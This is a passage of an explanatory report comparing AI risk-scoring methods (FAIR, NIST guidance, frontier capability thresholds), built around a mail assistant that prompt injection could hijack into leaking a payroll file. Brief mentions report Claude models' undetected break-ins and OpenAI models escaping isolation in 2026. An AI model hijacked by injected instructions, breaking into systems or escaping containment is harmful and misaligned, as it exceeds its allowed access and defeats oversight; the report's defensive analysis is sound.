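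### Missing tests of the scores

Scoring rules with weak mathematics could still be useful if systems with worse scores went on to have more incidents. The published methods for CBRA, AIVSS and AIRQ don't include a comparison of scores with later incidents. Version 0.8 of AIVSS only came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), so there has been little time to make one for that version.

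Adversa AI describes some of its checks as validation. It confirms that an agent with a demonstrated exploit scores higher than a similar agent without one, and that its factors cover every layer of a standard model of AI agents. These checks can catch mistakes in the score's design, but they can't show that the score predicts harm.

Testing AIRQ against past incidents would be circular, because a published attack raises an agent's attack-surface score. The threat multiplier causes the same problem for AIVSS. A fair test would fix the scores on a set date and count only later incidents. It would also need to account for how many people use each agent, since popular products attract more attackers and researchers.

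There is almost as little evidence on whether two raters would agree. Adversa AI says that differences between raters are "bounded but real" but gives no figures. The AI programs that produce its scores give very similar results when rerun on the same evidence, but those results could be wrong in the same way each time.

Bank regulators were in a good position to measure agreement between raters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told bankers in *Cybersecurity* (2016) that its examiners would complete the FFIEC tool for every bank by the end of 2017. Many banks could also complete it themselves, and examiners would discuss any differences with them. That would have produced pairs of independent ratings for the same bank, but the guidance doesn't include figures on how often they differed. The OCC also said it didn't expect any particular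 maturity level, which may have made banks less tempted to inflate their answers.

Small disagreements between raters can change a score substantially. If two raters differ by one level on both the mail assistant's autonomy and its impact, its CBRA total is 54 for one and 24 for the other. Rating a mitigation as strong instead of partial lowers the first AIVSS example from 7.4 (High) to 5.9 (Medium). In AIRQ, the mail assistant scores 2.0 if the rater counts email as network access and 1.1 if not. The company could find out how much this matters for its own systems by having two people rate the assistant separately and then compare their ratings.

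## How FAIR puts both into one estimate

With FAIR, raters estimate quantities, such as how many hostile messages the mail assistant receives in a year and how much a successful one costs, and multiply them to get an annual loss. Raters who instead score impact as a 2 or a 3 have little to check their answers against when they disagree. Exposure and controls don't get separate scores in FAIR because both affect the same few quantities.

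### The factor tree

The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, from The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. It divides both into a tree of smaller factors. The table shows the main factors for the mail assistant.

| Factor | Meaning | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often a possible attacker comes into contact with the asset | 10,000 messages a year |
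| Probability of action | The chance that a contact becomes an attack | 1% |
| Threat event frequency | Contact frequency × probability of action | 100 attacks a year |
| Vulnerability | The chance that an attack causes a loss | 5% |
| Loss event frequency | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | 5 losses a year |
| Loss magnitude | The cost of each loss | $40,000 |
| Risk | Loss event frequency × loss magnitude | $200,000 a year |

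Most contacts are harmless. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy* (2009), an early edition of the standard, gives the example of a bank executive who keeps a password on a sticky note. The cleaning crew comes near it a couple of hundred times a year, but most cleaners are honest, so the estimate is at most one attempt a year to misuse it. The mail assistant's 10,000 messages are contacts in the same sense, since any sender could attack.

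In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that an attack causes a loss, whereas in everyday security language a vulnerability is a flaw. Because this probability can't exceed 100%, there can't be more losses than attacks.

Loss magnitude has two parts. The primary loss is the direct cost of the event, such as the cost of investigating it. The secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as customers suing. For example, each successful attack on the mail assistant might cost $25,000 directly and carry a 10% chance of $150,000 in customer claims. The claims add an average of $15,000 per attack, so the average total loss is $40,000.

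The tree shows how a change to the system affects the estimate. A filter that halves vulnerability to 2.5% leaves 2.5 losses a year and an expected loss of $100,000. Removing the assistant's access to company files would leave much less to steal, though attackers could still hijack it. If this cuts the loss per event by 90%, to $4,000, the five losses cost $20,000 a year. The choice between the two also depends on how much the company needs the assistant to search its files.

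A popular alternative for combining exposure and control strength is to multiply threat by vulnerability and divide by controls. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* rejects this formula because it leaves out the size of the loss and because "threat" could mean either the force of an attack or the number of attacks.

### Resistance strength

An analyst who knows how many attacks took place and how many succeeded can calculate vulnerability directly. The mail assistant's 5% is a figure of this kind. Without such data, the analyst has to compare the attackers with the controls:

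Vulnerability = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat capability is the skill, time and resources an attacker can use, and resistance strength is how much of that capability the controls can withstand. FAIR expresses both as percentiles of attackers. Controls with a resistance strength of 95 should stop every attacker up to the 95th percentile.

FAIR uses percentiles because security has no natural unit of force, such as the pounds used to measure a rope's strength. In The Open Group's password example, an analyst can estimate what share of attackers would fail to crack a password of a given length and complexity, and use that share as the password's strength. The figure measures only resistance to cracking, not the chance that an employee hands the password over.

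Suppose the mail assistant's controls stay the same, with a resistance strength of 95, while its mix of attackers changes. If they are a cross-section of all attackers, vulnerability is 5%. If they all come from the more skilled half, one in ten is above the 95th percentile, so vulnerability is 10% and the expected loss is $400,000 a year. If they all come from the top tenth, vulnerability is 50% and the expected loss is $2 million a year.

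Nobody has ranked attackers by their skill at prompt injection, so a resistance strength percentile for the mail assistant would mostly restate its test results. The Open Group advises analysts to work as high in the FAIR tree as good data allow. They should estimate resistance strength, which is lower in the tree, only when that helps, for instance to compare two controls that the company hasn't bought yet.

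The Open Group's 2009 standard used an older term, "control strength", for resistance strength and rated it in five bands. A "high" control stopped all but the top 16% of attackers, and a "very high" one stopped all but the top 2%. The standard borrowed its analysis steps and charts from an introduction to FAIR that Jack Jones's firm, Risk Management Insight, published in 2006.

Control strength in this sense covered only resistance at the point of attack, so the lock on the executive's office door and the bank's hiring practices counted towards contact frequency instead. The 2009 text was imprecise about how to calculate vulnerability. It described a password with a strength of 80% facing attackers in the 90% range and called the difference vulnerability, which seems to imply 10%. Under the current definition, attackers who are all at the 90th percentile would beat that password every time,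 so vulnerability would be 100%.

### From single values to ranges

The company doesn't know that exactly 100 hostile messages will arrive next year, so The Open Group tells analysts to give a range for each factor, wide enough that they are 90% sure it contains the true value. To test a range, analysts imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. They win the first if the true value falls inside the range, and they have a 90% chance of winning the second by spinning a wheel. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range, which means it is too narrow.

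Suppose the company settles on these ranges:

- 50 to 175 hostile messages arrive in a year.
- Between 2% and 10% of them succeed.
- The average success costs between $10,000 and $100,000.

The analyst also chooses a distribution, which describes how likely each value in the range is. A log-normal distribution suits losses because most are fairly small and a few are very large. If all three factors are log-normal, their averages are close to the original 100 messages, 5% and $40,000.

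A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the three and records the result as the loss for one possible year. It repeats this thousands of times. With these ranges, the average is still about $200,000, but half of the simulated years cost less than about $130,000 and one in 20 costs more than about $620,000. The chance of losing more than $500,000 is about 8%, which the filter would reduce to about 1.5% if it reliably halved vulnerability.

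In this simple version, every success in a given year costs the same. A fuller simulation would draw the number of successes and then a separate cost for each. If the company had no success rates, the simulation could estimate vulnerability by repeatedly drawing an attacker's percentile and a resistance strength and counting how often the attacker's percentile was higher.

The simulation treats the factors as independent, as the Open Group does. If attackers send more messages in the years when the assistant is weakest, the average loss could be up to a fifth higher. Cox's objection to multiplying threat by vulnerability therefore still applies when the inputs are ranges.

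### Four types of control

The Open Group sorts controls by the factor they change. The table shows each control applied to the mail assistant on its own, with invented effects.

| Type | Factor it reduces | Example | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Contact frequency | Staff answer half of the outside mail themselves | $100,000 |
| Deterrent | Probability of action | A public warning cuts hostile messages from 1% to 0.8% | $160,000 |
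| Vulnerability | Vulnerability | A filter halves the success rate | $100,000 |
| Responsive | Loss magnitude | A fast response cuts the cost of each success to $30,000 | $150,000 |

In *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2*, Linford explains that a later revision kept the four types of controls but put them into two broader groups. Responsive controls mitigate losses, and the other three types prevent them.

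A deterrent works only on attackers who know about it and care. A public warning may not deter a program that sends the same hostile text to every address it finds. Monitoring isn't a separate type of control because it can affect several factors. For example, the mail assistant's log might discourage an employee who knows about it, or help staff contain a theft sooner.

FAIR defines a control as anything that could reduce the frequency or size of future losses, which includes many measures that lower exposure. For example, letting fewer people use the assistant shrinks its attack surface, and FAIR counts that as an avoidance control. FAIR therefore breaks loss down into its causes but does not separate exposure from controls.

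Removing file access is especially hard to classify. In the $20,000 calculation it is a responsive control because it reduces the loss from each hijacking, even though the company would do it before any attack. If the asset at risk is the payroll file, moving the file out of the assistant's reach prevents contact, so it is an avoidance control. The standard also lists access privileges as an example of a vulnerability control.

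The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* also lets controls affect different factors in the estimate. It treats limits on who can use an agent as reducing attack frequency, and a switch to pre-approved data as reducing vulnerability. Limiting which customer records an agent can read caps the loss magnitude.

The label doesn't affect the total as long as the analyst counts each effect once. An analyst could label a mail filter an avoidance control, because it stops messages before the assistant reads them, or a vulnerability control. Either way, the expected loss is $100,000.

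A company that wants to see exposure separately can run the estimate twice, with and without a set of controls. The Open Group says FAIR can produce both figures, but given Jones's objection to inherent risk, the analyst has to say which controls the higher figure leaves out.

The standard also has two warnings for low estimates. A risk is "fragile" if attacks are frequent and only one control prevents losses. The command-line agent in its sandbox would be fragile if people attacked it often. A risk is "unstable" if no control would stop an attack and losses are rare only because few people attack, as with the password on the sticky note. The Open Group notes that these warnings are lost when analysts translate the result into a label such as "moderate", so a reader who sees only the label could mistake either case for a well-protected system.

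### Fitting FAIR to AI systems

FAIR can handle accidents as well as attacks, because its threats include errors and failures. Sending a customer the wrong contract, for example, would be a separate scenario with its own frequency and cost. Harmful content is more difficult, because the analyst must decide what counts as a loss before estimating how often it occurs. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes a session in which practitioners discussed the problem of defining a loss event when a model produces undesirable text.

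There may be little data even on well-defined losses. The Open Group acknowledges that rare events are hard to estimate by any method, but points out that their absence also provides some evidence. If successful attacks on the mail assistant were independent and averaged five a year, the chance of a year without any would be less than 1%. Such a year would therefore be a good reason to lower the estimate, provided the company would have noticed a theft. FAIR doesn't count a breach as a loss event until someone detects it, so the two organisations that failed to notice the break-ins by Claude models would have recorded no losses.

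For disasters that have never happened, the analyst must rely on models and judgement. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would produce estimates that people could debate, though terrorism models also handle adaptive attackers poorly. There is no settled method for advanced AI yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two leading approaches and draw on a workshop of 22 experts to list open questions.

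A more basic limitation is that FAIR counts only the losses of one party, which the standard calls the primary stakeholder. This is usually the organisation that owns the asset. Harm to customers counts only if it causes the organisation a loss, for example through a lawsuit.

Suppose each success against the mail assistant costs customers $150,000, and they recover it from the company one time in ten. Their losses average $750,000 a year, but only $75,000 of that appears in the company's $200,000 estimate. The other $675,000 is left out because the company doesn't pay it. An accurate FAIR estimate can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous the assistant is for everyone else.

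The law can change how much of this harm the company pays for. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. If customers always recovered their $150,000, each success would cost the company $175,000 and the annual estimate would rise to $875,000, with no change to the assistant. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing interest in applying this rule to AI developers, but warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, so a FAIR estimate would still leave out part of the harm from a large enough disaster. An analyst who wants to include harm to outsiders can run a separate estimate from the outsiders' point of view.

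Resistance strength has a different problem. It is a percentile of attackers, so it falls when attackers get better tools. Suppose a tenth of the attackers who used to fail against the mail assistant can now succeed because of new AI tools. Its resistance strength falls from 95 to 85.5, and the expected loss rises from $200,000 to $580,000 a year, even though the assistant and its controls haven't changed.

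Better tools would probably increase the number of attacks too, since FAIR assumes that people are more likely to attack when it takes less effort. If hostile messages also doubled, the expected loss would be $1.16 million, twice what an analyst would estimate by updating only the success rate.

### The FAIR Institute's guidance for AI

The FAIR Institute has adapted the method for AI as FAIR-AIR. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out five steps for generative AI: describe the context, define the scenario, quantify it, choose treatments, and decide. The guidance on agents follows the same steps. Wan's *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* also applies the Institute's model of controls to agents and the people who use them.

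For the second step, the FAIR Institute recommends Meta's "Rule of Two". In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

This is close to the lethal trifecta, but the last property is broader because it includes actions such as changing a record. The Institute says that limiting an agent to two of the properties removes whole loss paths from the analysis. It puts vulnerability to targeted prompt injection close to 100% for an agent that has all three properties and no human approval or other validation.

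The mail assistant has all three. At a vulnerability of 100%, its expected loss would be $4 million a year instead of $200,000. That seems too high for ordinary hostile mail, given the much lower success rates in developers' published tests, but it may be reasonable for a determined attacker who makes many attempts. Removing one property doesn't remove every risk. In one of the Institute's examples, an agent that only sorts internal customer records could still help an employee obtain data improperly, at an estimated cost of $200,000.

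The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. In another example, an agent scans 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security problems. The Institute assumes that one scan in 200 leads to a damaging email, which would be 2.5 a day, but it gives the rate as 2.5 a week in its guidance. At the weekly rate, 130 emails a year at $50,000 to $250,000 each would cost $6.5 million to $32.5 million, while the Institute's stated range is $6 million to $12 million. At 2.5 a day, the annual cost would be about $46 million to $228 million.

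The Institute then recommends a package of controls, including a person who approves each email, and says these would reduce the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. To do that, the controls would have to stop all but about one in 240 of the damaging emails. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 720 test emails without a miss. The guidance doesn't report any such test, so the $50,000 figure is an assumption, though the controls may well be worth their $80,000 cost even if they are much weaker.

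The guidance deals with scarce data mainly by using outside benchmarks. For example, it multiplies 500,000 personal records by $150 each to get a loss of $75 million. This assumes that an attacker takes every record, so the result is closer to a blast radius than to the probable loss that FAIR estimates.

The FAIR Institute recognises that others may bear the harm. Its *Webinar* on AI research lists the company that builds a model, the company that hosts it, its users and society at large. Lebo and Wan's *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification* applies FAIR-AIR to the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, to examine whether there was material harm. The examples for agents, however, count costs to the company, such as settlements and brand damage.

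The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk. Are We Ready?* (2026) argues that one-off assessments can't keep up with AI. It calls for analysts to feed FAIR continuous information about how people use AI systems, how administrators have configured them and what outsiders can reach. Such monitoring could reveal that the mail assistant has gained access to a new folder, but not that attackers have found a better way to word their messages. To find that out, the company would have to test the assistant again with current attacks, and then replace the 5% with the new result.

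## How NIST guidance treats exposure and controls

FAIR requires a number for every factor. A company without good numbers can instead rate the mail assistant in words, using NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which combines likelihood and impact into a risk level from Very Low to Very High. Under other NIST standards, organisations choose a system's controls according to the harm it could cause, however unlikely. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations measure and document risk but gives no formula for calculating it.

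An organisation that applied all three NIST documents to the mail assistant would count a new filter in the SP 800-30 rating, ignore it when selecting the assistant's required controls, and record the filter's test results under the AI framework.

### Where exposure and controls enter SP 800-30

For each kind of attack, the rater judges how likely someone is to start it, how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and how bad the harm would be (the impact). One table combines the two likelihoods, and another combines the result with the impact. The three judgements correspond roughly to threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude in FAIR.

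Exposure and controls mostly affect the likelihood that an attack causes harm. NIST uses "vulnerability" to mean a weakness, often a missing or flawed control. A "predisposing condition" is a feature of the system or its surroundings that makes harm more or less likely once an attack starts, such as the lack of a network connection. The mail assistant's missing filter is a vulnerability, while the assistant's access to personal data and connection to outside mail are predisposing conditions.

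Controls can also affect whether anyone attacks. NIST notes that attackers may respond to a defence by changing their timing, target or method, and asks raters to explain how they accounted for this.

The scale for the severity of a vulnerability includes the state of the control that should fix it:

| Severity | State of the relevant control |
|---|---|
| Very High | Neither in place nor planned, or no remedy exists |
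| High | Planned but not in place, with substitutes that are at least minimally effective |
| Moderate | Partly in place and somewhat effective |
| Low | Fully in place and somewhat effective |
| Very Low | Fully in place, assessed and effective |

Only the lowest level requires anyone to have assessed the control. Most levels also describe how exposed the vulnerability is and how much harm it could cause, and these may indicate a different level from the state of the control. If the payroll folder is open and the company has installed a mediocre filter, the vulnerability is Very High by its exposure and Low by its control. The potential harm can also count twice, once in the severity of the vulnerability and again in the impact.

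Raters score a predisposing condition by how many systems or activities it applies to, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. For example, if only the mail assistant can open the payroll folder, that condition scores Very Low, no matter how much the folder contains.

NIST's worksheet for attacks has 13 columns, so a reader can see more than the final risk level. No column shows control strength alone, since the rater has already merged it into the severity of the vulnerability and the likelihood that the attack succeeds.

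### Rating the mail assistant

Suppose the company considers a $40,000 loss "significant", which makes the impact Moderate, and the loss of the payroll file "major", which makes that impact High. Hostile messages are almost certain to arrive, so the likelihood that an attack starts is Very High.

The likelihood of success depends on what the rater counts as one threat event. NIST allows it to be a single action or a set of related actions. A single hostile message has a 5% chance of success, which a rater could reasonably call "unlikely", or Low. A filter that halves this to 2.5% might make it "highly unlikely", or Very Low. But if the event is a year of hostile messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4% (Very High) without the filter and 92% (High) with it, assuming the attempts are independent.

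NIST's tables then give these risk levels:

| | Rated per message | Rated per year |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll folder open, no filter | Moderate | High |
| Payroll folder open, filter on | Low | High |
| Payroll folder closed, no filter | Moderate | Moderate |
| Payroll folder closed, filter on | Low | Moderate |

A company that rated each message would conclude that the filter helps and that closing the folder achieves nothing, while one that rated the whole year would conclude the opposite. Both would use the same facts and tables, and the filter would halve the expected loss in both cases.

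The levels also don't show how effective the filter is. With the folder closed, a filter that cut the success rate to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss from $200,000 to $4,000 a year, while one that cut the rate to 2.5% would reduce the loss only to $100,000. Yet both filters lower the risk to Low if it is rated per message, and both leave it at Moderate if it is rated per year. FAIR's numerical estimate would show the difference between them.

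NIST also provides a scale from 0 to 100, on which 0–4 is Very Low and 5–20 is Low. NIST explains that these numbers are scores based on evidence and judgement, not probabilities, so the 5% success rate does not translate directly into a score of 5. A rater who entered it as a 5 would put the assistant on the boundary between Very Low and Low, and the earlier test, with five successes in 100, was too small to show which side it belongs on. NIST warns that the choice of level for a borderline risk can significantly change an organisation's priorities.

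Frequent small losses are another problem, because the risk level in NIST's table cannot exceed the impact level. If an assistant made 10,000 mistakes a year and each cost $500, the company would lose $5 million. If it considered $500 a minor loss, the risk would still be Low. NIST partly addresses this by suggesting that organisations look at the cumulative impact when they have to choose between risks with similar ratings.

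The tables are only examples, and an organisation can use its own rule as long as it discloses that rule. NIST's suggestions include taking the larger of the two likelihoods, the smaller, or a weighted average. For a single message with the payroll folder open and no filter, NIST's table gives a Moderate risk, while using the larger likelihood gives High and using the smaller gives Low.

FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* calls the guide's method of combining the two likelihoods a failure of logic. The table does produce some odd results. For example, an attack that is unlikely to start but almost certain to succeed has a Moderate overall likelihood, although an attack can't succeed more often than it starts. The levels can be defended as scores, to which the laws of probability don't strictly apply. But then the company can't tell from "Moderate" how often to expect a loss, which is the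 usual difficulty with combining ranks.

For accidents, NIST attaches frequencies to the levels. An error that happens between one and ten times a year is Moderate, and one that happens more than 100 times a year is Very High. But Very High also covers any error that is "almost certain to occur". If the assistant sends a customer the wrong contract five times a year on average, there is a 99% chance that it will happen at least once in any year, so the error fits both Moderate and Very High.

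The rater can avoid most of this confusion by writing next to the level what counts as one event, what period the rating covers, and any underlying numbers. This takes one extra line, as in "Moderate for a year of hostile mail, about five successes expected."

### Impact levels and control baselines

US federal agencies must categorise their systems under the FIPS 199 standard. They give separate ratings of low, moderate or high to the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system. That level determines the system's baseline, a starting set of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The agency then adjusts the baseline to suit the system.

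If an agency ran the mail assistant, it might rate confidentiality high because of the payroll file, integrity moderate because a false reply could mislead a customer, and availability low because staff could answer the mail themselves. The assistant would need the high baseline. A new filter wouldn't change this, because the rating assumes the loss has already happened. Closing the payroll folder to the assistant might change it, because the worst leak would then be less serious.

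This is similar to the tiers in CBRA, but an agency can't get a lower baseline by citing its approval steps and sandboxes. The disadvantage is that the category doesn't reflect the attack surface. An archive that holds the same files but never receives outside mail would start with the same baseline as the assistant. NIST therefore tells organisations to use the categories together with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

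A baseline lists the controls a system should have, and an assessor must then check whether they work. Under NIST's assessment procedures, the assessor records whether each control satisfies its stated requirements. If the requirement is only that the agency scans incoming mail for malicious content, a filter that stops 60% of attacks and one that stops 99% could both pass.

### Choosing and scoring controls by threat

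The SP 800-53 baselines weren't designed for language models. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) set out a way to choose controls from the same catalogue for systems that contain AI. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and their method starts from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems.

SAFE-AI divides a system into its environment (such as networks and storage), its AI platform (the software), its model and its data. Assessors look for controls against each threat in all four parts, and at least one part has to address the threat. For prompt injection against the mail assistant, they might consider limits on outgoing connections in the environment, a mail filter in the platform, training the model to resist injected instructions, and tighter file permissions for the data. Checking all four parts makes it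 harder to rely on a mail filter and overlook the assistant's access to the payroll folder.

Kressel and colleagues also advise treating a model as sensitive if it changes after processing sensitive information, because someone may be able to extract the information by questioning it. A list of file permissions would miss this kind of exposure. If the company trained the mail assistant on old customer letters, removing its access to the letters would not necessarily remove the risk of leaking them.

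SAFE-AI discusses the residual risk alongside its controls and includes interview questions for assessors. This material helps an agency choose relevant controls and check them, but it does not establish how much protection each control provides.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, has tried to quantify control strength. Its threat-based method scores SP 800-53 controls against ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. Each control's "protection value" is based on the techniques it can help to prevent, detect or respond to. An assessor can then treat the failure of a control that counters dozens of techniques as more serious than the failure of one that counters two.

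A high protection value can reflect a control's breadth more than its strength. Suppose a simplified version of the scoring gave a control one point for each step of an attack it can prevent or detect. To steal a file through the mail assistant, an attacker has to get an instruction to the assistant, have it find the file, and have it send the file out in a reply. The assistant's log could detect all three steps, so it would score 3. A check that blocked every reply to an unknown address would score only 1, even though it could stop the theft and a log that someone reads once a week could not.

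The value also applies to the control as the catalogue describes it, so the assessor has to add evidence about the actual installation, such as whether this company's filter scans attachments or was out of service last week. Because ATT&CK mainly covers conventional attacks, a mail assistant would need similar scores for the techniques in ATLAS.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Organisations "map" a system's purpose, setting and possible harms, "measure" the risks with tests and other evidence, and "manage" them in order of priority. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

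Under the framework, organisations should record how likely and how large each impact is, regularly check whether their existing controls are effective, and document the residual risk to those who buy or use the system. It doesn't supply a scale for any of these or set an acceptable level of risk. The company could satisfy it with FAIR estimates, SP 800-30 levels or a written argument.

For the mail assistant, the "map" record would describe who can write to it and which folders it can open. The "measure" record would contain the filter's test results, the model version, and the types of message the testers used. Someone reading both records could tell exposure from control strength without a score for either. But two companies could follow the framework and still produce records that nobody can compare.

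The framework covers more kinds of harm than a security rating does. Kressel and colleagues reproduce NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks, which includes confident falsehoods, harmful bias and users' excessive reliance on a system. Documenting the risk to users would also account for the $675,000 a year in customer losses that the company left out of its FAIR estimate.

### NIST's AI security work in late 2026

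NIST is adapting its control baselines for AI in documents it calls overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The most recent document on the project's page is a January 2026 outline covering predictive AI. The project got its present name in October, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

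*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The text of the preliminary draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is organised by outcomes, which are the results an organisation's security work should achieve. An outcome such as limiting access to what a task requires gives the company a goal for the mail assistant, but it does not measure how well a filter works.

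NIST's work on agents began with its January 2026 request for information. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for the request, hoped to use the responses to develop ways to measure agent security (CAISI, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

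In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advised developers to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and to define severity scores for incidents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and their mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should make tests of the same attack easier to compare.

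NIST doesn't appear to have published a scale for the strength of AI controls in any of this work.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on technology risk, including AI risk, that encourages organisations to quantify risks in financial terms so that executives can compare them with other business risks.

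## How frontier capability thresholds treat safeguards

An agency that follows NIST's baselines chooses controls according to how much harm a system could do. Developers of frontier models use a similar rule, but base it on the model's capability. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before developing it further or releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

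Under frontier capability thresholds, a safeguard allows the developer to proceed but doesn't lower the model's capability level, so a model can be rated both dangerous and well protected.

These policies cover only very large harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The mail assistant's expected loss of $200,000 a year and the theft of the whole payroll file are both far below that threshold.

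### The biosafety comparison

Microbiologists rate the danger of a pathogen separately from the protection around it. US guidelines sort pathogens into risk groups 1 to 4, mainly by how serious the disease is and whether treatments exist. Laboratories have biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, which specify working practices, equipment and building design.

A pathogen's risk group and the biosafety level used to handle it often match, but not always. HIV is in risk group 3, but a laboratory can work at biosafety level 2 when testing blood samples that may contain it. It needs level 3 to grow the virus in quantity. Containment therefore depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen. Many laboratories assumed that the risk group determined the level, and in 2020 the World Health Organization revised its laboratory manual to rely less on fixed levels and more on assessing each procedure.

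Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels in 2023. At first, one level described both a model and its safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic separated the two, so that capability thresholds describe the model and safety levels describe its safeguards.

The comparison with biosafety levels is less helpful for control strength. An inspector can measure the air pressure in a level 3 laboratory, and the virus can't learn to defeat the ventilation. A new jailbreak can defeat an AI safeguard, and a capable model may escape its isolation, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

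### OpenAI's change of method

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, scored each model before and after mitigation in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each score was low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if all its scores after mitigation were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

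The scorecard showed both inherent and residual risk, but the decision depended only on the residual score. OpenAI therefore had to count its safeguards as lowering the model's risk level, even if they didn't change what the model could do.

OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI also added safeguards reports, which it uses with its capabilities reports to decide whether to approve a model.

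Deciding whether to deploy a model still requires a judgement about residual risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm, but the framework doesn't attach a probability to "sufficiently".

The rule was also incomplete. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

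The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be current. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit European and Californian rules, and kept the framework as the foundation. In August, it promised to revise the framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses capabilities and safeguards separately.

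### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current policies

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is an example of the conditional rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put the stronger safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need still stronger ones.

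*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one of their purposes was to make companies work urgently on mitigations. A company that has promised not to train a model above a certain capability level without safeguards has a strong reason to get them ready in time.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a response to both the benefits and the shortcomings of the old one. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. It separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and some of its commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and includes a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for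 external review.

A Risk Report considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together and assesses the overall risk, which is closer to a residual-risk rating than the old rule was. However, an overall assessment gives the company more room for judgement and is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed trigger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI accepts that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

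Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company has to make a case that its mitigations reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable as part of this process, and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside appraisal, considers these an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

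| Policy | What triggers safeguards | Who judges them sufficient | How it treats residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 version | High capability before release, Critical capability during development too | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group | A judgement that safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm |
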